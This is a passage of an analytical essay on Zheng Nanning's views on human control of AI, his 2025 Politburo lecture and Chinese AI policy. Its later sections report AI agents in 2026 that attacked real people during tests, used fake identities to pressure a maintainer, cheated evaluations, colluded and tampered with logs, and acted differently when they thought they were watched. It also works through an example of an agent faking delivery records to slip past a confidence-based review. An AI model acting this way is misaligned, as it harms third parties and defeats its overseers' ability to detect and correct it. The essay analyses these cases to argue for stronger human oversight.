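However, it doesn't show that robots must keep learning as they work. Stored recordings of robot movements are static data too. Zheng and his colleagues ask for larger and better collections of such recordings, so their real objection seems to be to data that leave out touch, force and movement. Driverless taxis must react to a cyclist at once, but they needn't update their networks while driving. Engineers can train the software on past and simulated journeys, then send the same version to every car.

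SayCan challenges the claim more directly. Its language model had learned from text, yet it could choose useful steps for a real robot to carry out in a kitchen. Knowledge acquired without a robot's body can therefore help control a robot. Zheng and his colleagues accept this when they recommend large models for planning.

But the language model didn't control the robot's movements. SayCan needed other networks, trained on robot data, to estimate which skills would work and to carry them out.

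Developers now train leading language models by trial and error on computer tasks as well as on static data. This is a kind of interaction, though not a physical one.

Driverless taxis now operate in city traffic, so it is hard to argue that models trained on static data work only in simple settings. The more modest claim that learning on the job makes robots more reliable is still plausible. A proper test would be to give the same model to two groups of robots, let only one group learn on the job, and compare them a few months later on objects that neither group had seen.

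Physical data also remains scarce. In a 2026 review of embodied intelligence, Hao Jianye, Tang Hongyao and Zheng Yan of Tianjin University still list collecting high-quality data, building large embodied models and training them efficiently as severe challenges. They also list quick adaptation from a few examples, which Zheng Nanning called for in 2016, as an open problem.

### Opaque models and value alignment

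Zheng and his colleagues discuss danger mainly as an engineering problem. They write that large models are "black boxes" whose decisions are opaque and whose behaviour is hard to predict. This can lead a robot to act abnormally around people and breakable things, and it limits how well embodied intelligence can be controlled. As a remedy, they propose causal reasoning backed by knowledge of the world, which they call a key precondition for safe operation.

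A robot that understood causes would probably have fewer accidents. It might foresee, for instance, that pulling out the bottom carton would bring down the stack. But better foresight alone wouldn't ensure that its owners could stop it or find out why it had acted.

The article is also inconsistent on this point. It recommends combining large models with embodied intelligence and says this will make the robots' behaviour easier to explain and control, but the next page says that using large models in robots threatens both explainability and control. The first claim may mean that a robot with a language model can explain itself in words. Such explanations are useful only if they match what produced the behaviour.

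Zheng and colleagues also call, in half a sentence, for "value alignment" to ensure that what generative models produce conforms to ethical norms. For a robot, actions matter more than generated content, since a machine in a nursing home could speak kindly to a patient and still grip her arm too hard. Elsewhere they note that safety varies between products and that industry standards and supervision are incomplete.

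The 2025 paper does not discuss superintelligence or the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it.

On the contrary, they welcome machines that evolve by themselves. They criticize ordinary models for being unable to achieve "advanced intelligence" that can evolve autonomously, and they hope embodied systems will become more autonomous in open environments. They mostly use "evolution" to mean that a robot adjusts its strategies through experience, as in the carton example, and they don't propose that it should redesign itself or build its successors.

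Wu Yongming of Alibaba, whom Hannas and colleagues also quote, goes much further than Zheng and his colleagues, who describe the next stage as "human-like" cognition and predict nothing beyond it. Wu expects AI that interacts with the real world to improve itself until it surpasses human intelligence.

Even modest self-improvement raises a problem that the paper doesn't address. After six months of learning on the job, a robot no longer behaves quite as it did when inspectors approved it. It may have become more careful, or learned to work faster by passing closer to people. Someone would need to decide how much a robot may change before it has to be tested again.

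### China's "risks" and the policy advice

The article's section on the "risks" (风险) that China faces in embodied intelligence is about falling behind. Zheng and his colleagues list weak basic research, immature open-source platforms, poor long-term planning, and unsuitable ways of training and assessing researchers. They complain that funders judge basic research by whether it leads to products, and that industrial projects receive little money but are expected to bring quick profits. Scientists therefore choose short, safe projects. Zheng had made much the same complaint in 2016, so this part of the article probably reflects his own opinion.

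Their account of the market is less careful. They cite a forecast that worldwide sales of humanoid robots would exceed $50 billion in 2025, the same figure they give for industrial robots. At $50,000 each, that would mean a million humanoids in one year. Beijing planned to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots between 2025 and 2027, according to Hannas and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues recommend six subjects for research. One is the three-domain model. The others are how abilities emerge in large generative models, how to divide computation between robots and distant data centres, groups of cooperating machines, models small enough to run inside a robot, and humanoids for work such as elderly care. Their call for value alignment is part of the recommendation on large generative models, which also covers methods for making the models' decisions more transparent.

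They advise the government to strengthen national laboratories and create a national innovation centre for embodied intelligence. They also recommend steady funding for basic research across AI, robotics, neuroscience and cognitive science, with "enough patience" to judge scientists by original work instead of short-term returns. Finally, they recommend that the government help universities and companies share computing power, data and open-source software. Zheng's university hosts one of the national key laboratories that would benefit from the first recommendation.

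Zheng and his colleagues advise Chinese researchers to work with well-known international open-source projects. They also want an open-source platform under Chinese control, to escape what they call the "overbearing terms" of GitHub, the American website where programmers share code. They praise DeepSeek for releasing its models openly while keeping key products closed. None of the three recommendations concerns safety testing, limits on autonomy or the power to shut a machine down.

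## The April 2025 Politburo lecture

Zheng lectured to the Politburo at a collective study session on 25 April 2025, eleven weeks before he and his colleagues submitted their paper on embodied intelligence. At these sessions, the Politburo hears a lecture on a chosen subject, and the General Secretary then gives a speech. Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, introduced these sessions in December 2002. Zheng's was the second on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in October 2018.

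### How a study session works

Politburo members can propose subjects from the policy areas they oversee, and party bodies can submit others, as Gore explains in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020). The General Secretary presumably makes the final choice. Xi also chairs many of the party groups that submit proposals, as Hart points out in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (2021), so he can shape the list as well as veto items on it.

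The party's Central Policy Research Office then works with ministries and institutes to find a lecturer. The General Office, which runs the party leadership's daily business, gives an institution its subject three to six months before the lecture, according to interviews with several past lecturers in *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011). The institution nominates a speaker and assembles a team to write a draft, which the General Office returns with suggestions. Zhang Baijia, a party historian who lectured in 2008, went through at least three or four drafts. Lecturers can also have up to three dress rehearsals, according to ChinaTalk.

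Lecturers have to keep to the agreed text. Jia Kang, an economist who spoke on tax reform in 2010, told Wu and colleagues that lecturers could not raise points outside their notes. Zhou Dadi, who spoke on energy in 2005, said lecturers may express an opinion but must also present opposing views and identify the mainstream one. Zhang said the final draft largely did not reflect the speaker's personal opinion, but thought that specialists in science and economics had more freedom than those who spoke on politics. These accounts all date from Hu's time. If specialists still have more freedom, Zheng had more say over his lecture than a party historian would have had, but he still couldn't use it simply to present his own views.

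A session lasts about two hours. Gore reports that the lecture usually takes 80 minutes, the discussion 30 and the General Secretary's closing remarks 10. Xi tends to speak longer. Gore estimates that Xi's first speech, in 2012, took 45 to 50 minutes, based on its published length. Xi has also replaced many of the scholars with officials. All 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, whereas Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his first term. In April 2017, for example, the heads of the central bank and two financial regulators lectured on financial security, according to China Daily.

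Xinhua's public readout names the subject and the lecturer and summarises some of Xi's remarks, but leaves out the discussion. The leaders may get the whole lecture on paper, as they did from an earlier lecturer named Xu, who spent six months on several drafts, according to China Daily (2007). The party occasionally publishes one of Xi's speeches in full years later. His November 2015 remarks on Marxist economics came out in August 2020, so a fuller version of his 2025 remarks on AI may still appear.

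The most popular explanation for the session's timing is DeepSeek, which released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. ChinaTalk's anonymous author considers DeepSeek the obvious reason and calculates that planning from January would lead to a lecture in April. If Zheng had the usual three to six months to prepare, his invitation arrived between late October 2024 and late January 2025. R1 can therefore explain the session only if he had about three months, the shortest preparation past lecturers describe.

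### Xi's remarks, phrase by phrase

The readout's one sentence about Zheng, which mentions his "suggestions for work", is standard wording. People's Daily Online lists the current Politburo's sessions up to April 2026, and its entries for all 20 lecturers use nearly the same words, whether the subject was employment or border defence. The phrase is therefore not evidence that Zheng pressed for anything in particular. The next sentence, that the Politburo listened studiously and held a discussion, is also standard.

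In CSET's translation, Xi's remarks start with China's position. He called AI a strategic technology leading a new technological revolution, nearly the same words he used in 2018, as quoted in China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026). He then told officials to "face disparities head-on". CSET's version lacks the sentence explaining which disparities he meant. In that sentence, which appears in the Chinese text printed with CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi admits to shortcomings in basic theory and key technologies.

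To overcome them, Xi wanted more basic research and a concentrated effort on "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software". In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute took this as a direct response to American chip controls. Bill Bishop wrote in his newsletter Sinocism that the session was bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei.

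Xi also wanted the resulting hardware and software to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which DigiChina's editor explains in a note as free of risky dependence on foreigners. Further on, Xi used "controllable" (可控) about the safety of AI. A Chinese-made chip could be controllable in the first sense while running a program that nobody can stop, so you can't tell how much Xi worries about runaway machines by counting how often he uses the word.

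Xi listed China's advantages in applying AI as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many possible uses and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead innovation in cooperation with universities and users, and the state to plan computing capacity and open up more data. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in DigiChina's forum that China sees its competition with the United States as one it can win through adoption rather than as a race to AGI. Xi clearly emphasized adoption, but the contrast with AGI is Loke's own, since he mentioned neither AGI nor the United States, though he did speak of winning superiority in AI.

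His remarks on talent covered AI teaching at every stage of education, AI literacy for the whole population, and better career support and evaluation for researchers. He also listed policies that should help, including tax, government procurement and intellectual property. In CSET's translation, he asks officials to do a good job of "writing S&T financing documents", but this misreads an idiom that compares a task to composing an essay (做好科技金融文章). Sinocism correctly translates the phrase as making good use of finance for science and technology.

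The paragraph on danger attracted the most attention abroad. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. To ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, he asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two. Xi had already used the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" at the 2018 session. The three-part system was new in this form, although ethics guidelines from 2021 and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan refer to similar mechanisms.

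Xi did not name a particular technology or accident. Monitoring and early warning could apply equally to a model that resists shutdown, a wave of AI-assisted fraud, or a power grid failure. Wagner and Zhou consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the most extreme risks.

Xi ended by saying that AI can be an "international public good" (国际公共产品) and promising to help developing countries build up their technology. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the phrase came directly from a 2024 statement on AI safety that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Venice. ChinaTalk's author reads it more carefully, pointing out that Xi said "international", which Xinhua's English report changed to "global", and that he was talking about the benefits of AI. Xi may have borrowed wording from the Venice statement, but he didn't adopt its argument that making AI safe benefits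 everyone.

Neither the Chinese nor the English readout mentions general AI, superintelligence, language models, generative AI or agents. Helen Toner of CSET concluded in DigiChina's forum that the Politburo did not seem especially interested in these developments, though she allowed that it might only be avoiding them in public. The second explanation is more likely. The Politburo had used the Chinese term for general AI in April 2023, and four days after the session Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre that concentrates on large models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The omission shows what the party chose to publicise, not that Xi thinks general AI is impossible or that Zheng avoided the subject.

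Xi is also not reported to have mentioned hybrid or embodied intelligence, causal models, intuition or keeping people in the loop, which are all part of Zheng's own vocabulary.

### Adviser or messenger

Zheng's opinions may have had some effect if lecturers really inform the leadership. Triolo describes the sessions as important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders and for Xi to signal his preferences. Policy has sometimes followed a lecture. Wu and colleagues report that Zhang Li, an education researcher, lectured on education reform in August 2006, and that the government announced free places for trainee teachers at six universities the following May. Zhou Dadi believed that his energy lecture laid the foundation for later policies.

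The sequence is weak evidence that the lecture influenced policy, however, because the party picks subjects that officials are already working on. A new policy would often follow even if the lecturer said nothing useful. Jia Kang described the influence of the lectures as "subtle and imperceptible" and rejected the idea that a single lecture could directly shape policy.

ChinaTalk takes the opposite view, that lecturers are there mainly "to bring exactly what Xi expects" rather than to contribute ideas of their own. Gore calls the sessions under Xi a "political charade". Later documents fit this reading. According to Hart, when two Chinese agencies issued guidance on blockchain in 2021, they cited Xi's speech at the 2019 session on the subject.

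Xi's remarks in April 2025 also covered tax, chips, schools and diplomacy, so his staff had almost certainly drafted them before Zheng spoke that afternoon. Zheng's earlier drafts could still have influenced the remarks, since the party's staff had probably been reading those drafts for months.

ChinaTalk supports its view by portraying Zheng as an ideal match for Xi's priorities. Computer vision is central to state surveillance, the government had just named embodied intelligence as a future industry, and Zheng had spent years training AI students. He also shares Xi's enthusiasm for fitness and claims he can do 50 push-ups in one go. Some of this is hindsight, since one could make a similar list for many senior Chinese engineers. If the party had chosen a specialist in language models, commentators would have found that choice just as fitting.

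AI Safety in China reports that Zheng was a delegate to three successive national party congresses and has rarely discussed large models in public. He was 72 or 73 when he lectured, whereas most lecturers up to 2011 had been around 50, and the oldest 73. The organisers evidently didn't insist on someone close to the newest research, and may have preferred someone the party had known for decades.

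The evidence best fits a lecture that was part explanation and part endorsement of settled policy. Zheng seems to have used the 80 minutes to explain how AI works and where China was weak, speaking from a text that party staff had approved. It is not known whether he changed anybody's mind.

### The comparison with Bengio and Hinton

ChinaTalk also offers a more hopeful interpretation, arguing that both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks. Gao Wen, for example, had co-written a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Xi had also sent a letter of praise to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist prominent in international talks on AI safety. ChinaTalk therefore likens Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton rather than to Yann LeCun. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's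 highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but Bengio and Hinton have since warned that AI could escape human control and even wipe out humanity, which LeCun considers far-fetched.

The comparison with Bengio and Hinton suits Gao better than Zheng. Zheng's warnings in 2016 show that he is not an uncritical supporter of AI, but he has not made the danger of losing control of it a main subject of his public work, as Bengio and Hinton have. He and his colleagues left that danger out of their 2025 paper, and the danger he described to officials in July 2026 was hallucination.

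On technical questions, Zheng is closer to LeCun. Both hold that language models don't understand the world and that machines need internal models of how it works. LeCun also scorns the worst fears about AI, but Zheng has expressed no such scorn and shouldn't be assumed to share it. In his published writings, he sides with neither camp.

Yao is a poor guide to why the party chose Zheng. He has not lectured the Politburo on AI, and he is also famous for training computer scientists, which would be reason enough for a letter from Xi. That leaves two lecturers, seven years apart, and a warning about risk does little to distinguish either from other senior scientists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who feared losing control of AI would pick somebody who had publicly warned about it 90% of the time, and that leaders without this fear would do so 70% of the time, because such warnings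 are so common. Anyone who started with even odds that the leaders were afraid should then move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Xi's words about risk are better evidence of official concern than his choice of lecturer. Singer called them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. But other people may have influenced these remarks more than Zheng did. ChinaTalk notes that they resemble papers a new Chinese AI safety association had circulated in Paris a few weeks earlier, which proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe. It also mentions that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor active in AI safety, had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. "Early warning" and "emergency response" are ordinary terms in emergency management, so officials could have applied them to AI without Zheng's help.

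### Comparing the readout with Zheng's papers

Several of Xi's themes do have counterparts in what Zheng said before the session or wrote after it.

| Xi, April 2025 | Zheng before the session | Zheng and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More basic research | Pursue basic and applied research together (2016) | Steady funding for basic research |
| Better evaluation of researchers | Pressure for results discourages ambitious projects (2016) | Judge scientists by original work |
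| Planned computing capacity and open data | Universities need companies' help with data and computing (2018) | Help universities and companies share both |
| Independent Chinese software | No close match | An open-source platform under Chinese control |
| AI that is controllable | Powerful AI must stay under human control (2016) | Causal reasoning as a condition for safe robots |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | No close match | No close match |

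The table does not establish that Xi taught Zheng or that Zheng taught Xi. The July paper came out of a project that probably began in 2024, but Zheng and his colleagues submitted it after the readout had appeared, and researchers who want state money have good reason to echo the General Secretary. Zheng's 2016 remarks can't be echoes of a 2025 speech, but they could reflect older party language that Xi was also using, as "grabbing with both hands" certainly did.

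Some overlap would occur even if neither man influenced the other, because Party staff look for a lecturer whose opinions suit the occasion and then edit his drafts. Both men could also have drawn on the same sources, such as the 2017 national plan or advice from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, to which Zheng belongs.

Distinctive wording, like the technical terms that the 2017 plan shared with Zheng's article, would be better evidence of his influence, but the 2025 readout contains none. Calls for basic research and better treatment of scientists are so common in China that hundreds of academics could claim to have inspired them. The readout's most specific proposal, the system of monitoring and emergency response, has the least connection to Zheng's papers. Drafts of his lecture with the staff's corrections would settle much of this question, but the party has not published any.

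### From the session to Xi's speech of July 2026

The emphasis on applications became policy in the AI Plus initiative of August 2025. In January 2026 the Politburo held another session on technology, this time on future industries, with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In DigiChina's second forum on Xi and AI, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said that Xi warned at this session about losing control of future technologies in general.

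On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that repeats parts of the 2025 readout word for word. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the repeated wording includes "safe, reliable and controllable" and the phrase for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The sentence on aligning countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards is nearly identical. These were plainly standing policy by then.

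Xi also went further than in 2025. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI must always remain under human control. He called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, though the science ministry had already used the term in its 2018 call for research. Xi again mentioned neither general AI nor superintelligence.

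Two of his other phrases sound like Zheng, but they are weak evidence of a connection. "Human-machine collaboration" had been a stock phrase since the 2017 plan, and by 2026 people in the robotics industry commonly said that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one.

The promise to developing countries led to a new institution the day before the speech, when 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. On 30 July the Politburo called for further work on AI Plus and a better system of AI governance, according to Harbin's public broadcaster. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang was still promoting the new organisation to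 foreign executives in October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how far the July speech reflects fear of AI itself. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in DigiChina's second forum, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and links it to the progress of Chinese models, since officials could treat the safety of the most powerful systems as a distant problem while those models lagged. Arcesati doubts that Xi was thinking of machines with aims of their own. She cites an essay, published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech, that interprets human control more broadly as preserving people's judgment and power.

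Lu attributes the stronger language of 2026 to events after Zheng's lecture. If Lu is right, that language doesn't show that the party chose Zheng in 2025 because it feared losing control of AI.

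## What his kind of human control covers

Zheng said in 2016 that powerful AI must remain "completely under human control", and Xi made much the same demand in July 2026. Neither explained what a person should be able to do when a machine goes wrong. Zheng's designs are more specific, because most give a person a particular power at a particular moment. How much control this provides depends on when the person can overrule the machine and what conditions that requires.

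### When a person can overrule the machine

| Case | Who starts the intervention | Who has the last word | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loop (2017) | The machine, usually by reporting low confidence | The person on referred cases, the machine on the rest | As long as the case can wait |
| Shared driving (2017) | Driver or car | Unclear, since each can correct the other | Seconds |
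| Medical diagnosis (2017) | Nobody has to, because the doctor decides every case | The doctor | Usually minutes to days |
| Embodied robot (2025) | The person sets the task, with no later step for overruling | The robot, once it has started | Often less than a second |

The confidence loop works only if the machine's score is low when its answer is wrong, and if the person is likely to do better.

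Shared driving needs a driver alert enough to take over in time and a rule for when the driver and the car disagree. Suppose a driver crosses the lane line to avoid a dog that the car hasn't detected, and the car misclassifies this as drowsiness and steers back. The car may hit the dog if it can override the driver, but if the driver can always override the car, it can't help a driver who really is falling asleep.

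Medicine gives people the most control of the four, but the doctor needs independent evidence, such as an examination of the patient. A doctor who knows the patient only from the software's summary makes the final decision with little to base it on.

People have the least control over the robot, because it makes decisions in real time once it has its task. Zheng and colleagues want capable chips inside the robot partly because communication with a distant data centre can be too slow, and a person would take even longer to respond. A commercial robot would presumably have an emergency stop button, but they don't mention one in their account of how people and robots interact. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example while the robot is lifting a patient out of bed.

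### Mistakes and unwanted aims

Zheng mostly designs for a machine that does its best at the job it was given, reports its uncertainty truthfully, and fails because it lacks some knowledge. Similarly, in later remarks on opaque models, he and his colleagues attribute robots' abnormal behaviour to a poor grasp of causes.

Machines can also go wrong for reasons other than ignorance. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that monitoring should detect whether a system "makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions, or pursues an unsanctioned strategy". An AI agent that manages a pharmacy's stock could do all three. It makes a mistake if it misreads a smudged label and orders the wrong drug. It takes an unauthorised action if it spends more than its limit. If its owner judges it by how rarely drugs run out, it could fill the shelves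 with cheap drugs that nobody needs, which is a strategy the owner never wanted.

Better knowledge would prevent the first problem but might make the third worse, because an agent that understood the market would be better at finding useless cheap drugs.

An "unwanted aim" here means that the system reliably steers towards a result that people didn't want, often because training rewarded something close to what they wanted. This doesn't require feelings, self-awareness or deceit. The pharmacy agent might describe its strategy to anyone who asked.

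Scheming is a more serious possibility. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, testified about it to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he defines scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while concealing their abilities and intentions. A scheming model could report whatever confidence score served those goals.

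### Why low confidence would not trigger a review

The loop can fail even without any deceit about the score. It refers a case to a person when

c < τ,

where c is the machine's confidence that its result will count as right and τ is the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery company sets τ at 90% and uses an AI agent to schedule its vans. Training rewarded the agent for parcels recorded as delivered on time. When a traffic jam delays a van, the agent can reroute it, which has a 70% chance of producing an on-time record, or simply enter the parcel as delivered, which has a 99% chance.

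1. The agent compares the two options by their chance of producing an on-time record, because training rewarded that.
2. It chooses the false entry and reports 99% confidence.
3. The loop compares 99% with the threshold of 90% and lets the action through.
4. No person sees the case, so no correction enters the training data, and the company's records show a success.

The agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 99 out of 100 such entries do produce an on-time record. But that is confidence about the record, rather than about actually being on time. An honest agent that considered only rerouting would have reported 70% and asked for help, so the loop interrupts the honest agent but not this one. A more capable agent wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be even surer of getting the record it was trained to get.

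The company could instead ask the agent how likely the customer is to have the parcel on time. For the false entry, the right answer is close to zero, and an answer that low would bring in a person. This works if the agent answers truthfully and its answer determines whether it can act, but neither is guaranteed.

Zheng's 2017 loop also brings in a person when the system behaves abnormally. This could catch the false entry if something other than the agent's own confidence detects the problem. For example, a separate program could compare delivery records with the vans' locations.

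Testing the agent beforehand gives less protection than it seems to. If an agent makes no false entries in 1,000 tests, the company can normally be 95% sure that the true rate is below about 0.3%, since

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. If it can recognise a test and act differently, a thousand clean results may provide almost no evidence of how it behaves at work.

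### What AI agents did in 2026

In a July 2026 test, UK AISI, a British government institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

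Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

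The people who set the challenge wanted Mythos 5 to retrieve the data, but they did not want it to go as far as it did. The model also seems to have acted partly out of ignorance. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the challenge in simulation and found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated too, but gave invalid reasons. A defender of Zheng's framework could therefore attribute the attack to a factual error.

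However, Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it correctly answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought it was in a simulation.

Anthropic had already found a similar mixture when it investigated several incidents. It named two recurring problems: biased reasoning, in which its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Ordinary ignorance should produce errors in both directions, so a model should sometimes stop because it mistakes a simulation for reality. If the errors mostly favour carrying on, giving the model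 more facts may not be enough.

Another of the institute's tests makes a strong case for a human-in-the-loop design. Its staff had accidentally made a cybersecurity task impossible to solve. A machine able to recognize its limits should have reported failure or asked for help. UK AISI reports that the model instead kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing systems. People found out because separate software detected the activity and a security alert went off, not because the model expressed any doubt.

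The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from the independent evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI studying how this happened, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report. A summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat throughout the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

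As far as this account shows, these agents were pursuing a good score rather than a secret plan of their own. But a high confidence score would have meant only that they expected the cheating to work. The case also complicates one of Zheng's hopes. In their 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues recommend research on machines that cooperate autonomously, so that group intelligence can emerge in factories and disaster zones, but OpenAI's agents cooperated autonomously on something nobody had asked them to do.

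### Recognising a test

A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can cause trouble in two opposite ways. In the British incident, Mythos 5 often treated real people as part of a simulation, which made an attack more likely. A model that correctly recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and so look safer than it is.

This second possibility makes improvements hard to interpret. Newer Claude models from the same family as Mythos 5 behaved better when investigators tested them. But Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, but much of an improvement due to awareness could disappear when a model believes it is no longer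 being tested.

UK AISI published further findings in December. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

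### The case for required approval

Human control still limits a system, whatever its aims, if the system can't complete a consequential action without a person's approval. Zheng's medical example already works this way, because the doctor's authority doesn't depend on the computer's confidence.

The open-source maintainer had the same kind of authority. The agent needed approval to add its code to the project, and the maintainer could refuse without knowing who wrote it or why. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) applies a similar principle to AISI's own tests, which must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected".

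An example with invented numbers shows the difference from the confidence loop. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and is highly confident about all 100. The confidence loop stops none of them. Now suppose a person must approve every action that spends money, deletes records or contacts outsiders. If there are 500 such actions, including 90 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer recognises nine harmful actions in ten, the review stops 81 harmful actions while checking only 5% of all actions. But the company has to decide which kinds of action need approval, because leaving that to the agent would bring back the original problem.

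Requiring human approval also leaves value judgments to people, as Zheng wanted. A town council can reject a machine's plan to demolish a playground for a faster junction, even if the machine is far better at traffic engineering. But the councillors must first know that the plan removes the playground, and they may have to rely on the machine's description for that information. People can therefore have the final say on values and still decide badly because their information is bad.

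### Speed, volume, persuasion and competition

Some actions, such as the movements of a robot's hand, happen too fast for a person to approve each one. A person can instead set limits in advance on the robot's force and speed, and on which rooms it may enter, but must do so before anyone knows exactly what the robot will meet. OpenAI's software agents took only four hours to find their way of cheating, so a weekly review would have come far too late.

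The volume of requests is another difficulty. If 1,200 agents each asked for approval every ten minutes, they would make 7,200 requests an hour. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could handle 30 an hour, so the company would need 240 reviewers at any time. Most companies would rather use software to choose which requests people see. Having one leading AI agent monitor another is already typical, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

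Such a monitor improves on Zheng's loop because it doesn't have to share the first agent's aims or rely on that agent's confidence. But the person again sees only what a machine selects. If the monitor classifies a harmful action as safe, the action goes through, much as a mistake made with high confidence does in the 2017 design.

The reviewer can also be persuaded. Automation bias already leads people to accept a machine's wrong advice when the machine isn't trying to influence them. The maintainer withstood deliberate pressure, but one refusal is weak evidence that people usually will. Suppose an agent could make 50 separate attempts, each with a 95% chance of refusal. The chance that at least one would succeed is

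1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A second reviewer, or a limit on repeated requests, would reduce the risk but take more time.

Competition may do more than any of this to remove people. If an agent writes a program in 10 minutes and then waits 20 minutes for approval, a rival that skips the approval can write three in the same time. Hobbhahn reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. People may still review the work Claude leads, but they have more to check as AI takes on more of it.

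The pressure to cut human review also grows as the system takes fewer harmful actions. A reviewer who stops one action in 100,000, rather than one in a hundred, looks like a waste of money, even if that one action would have been a disaster. The 2017 article's goal of using as little human help as possible also favors less review.

A government can weaken the incentive by requiring every competitor to have human review. China's guidelines on remote staff for driverless taxis do something similar. Such a rule costs money, and it helps only if the staff can see what is going wrong and have time to act.

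### Zheng's conclusions and what follows from his designs

Zheng himself calls for people to judge doubtful results, for doctors to make the final diagnosis, and for humans to have complete control over powerful AI. He also thinks causal reasoning would make robots easier to control.

The assumption that machines fail from ignorance and report their uncertainty truthfully is an inference from how these designs work, not a principle he stated. The conclusion that his confidence trigger would miss a capable system with an unwanted aim is also an inference. Requiring approval for every consequential action extends his medical example to cases he didn't discuss, so its merits and limits shouldn't be attributed to him.

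Zheng can't fairly be blamed for failing to foresee, in the 2017 article, agents that invent identities to pressure a programmer. That failure is harder to excuse in the 2025 paper, because Gao Wen's paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence had appeared four years earlier. An engineer could add required approval to Zheng's loop without changing the rest, but people would then have to do more of the work he hoped to spare them.
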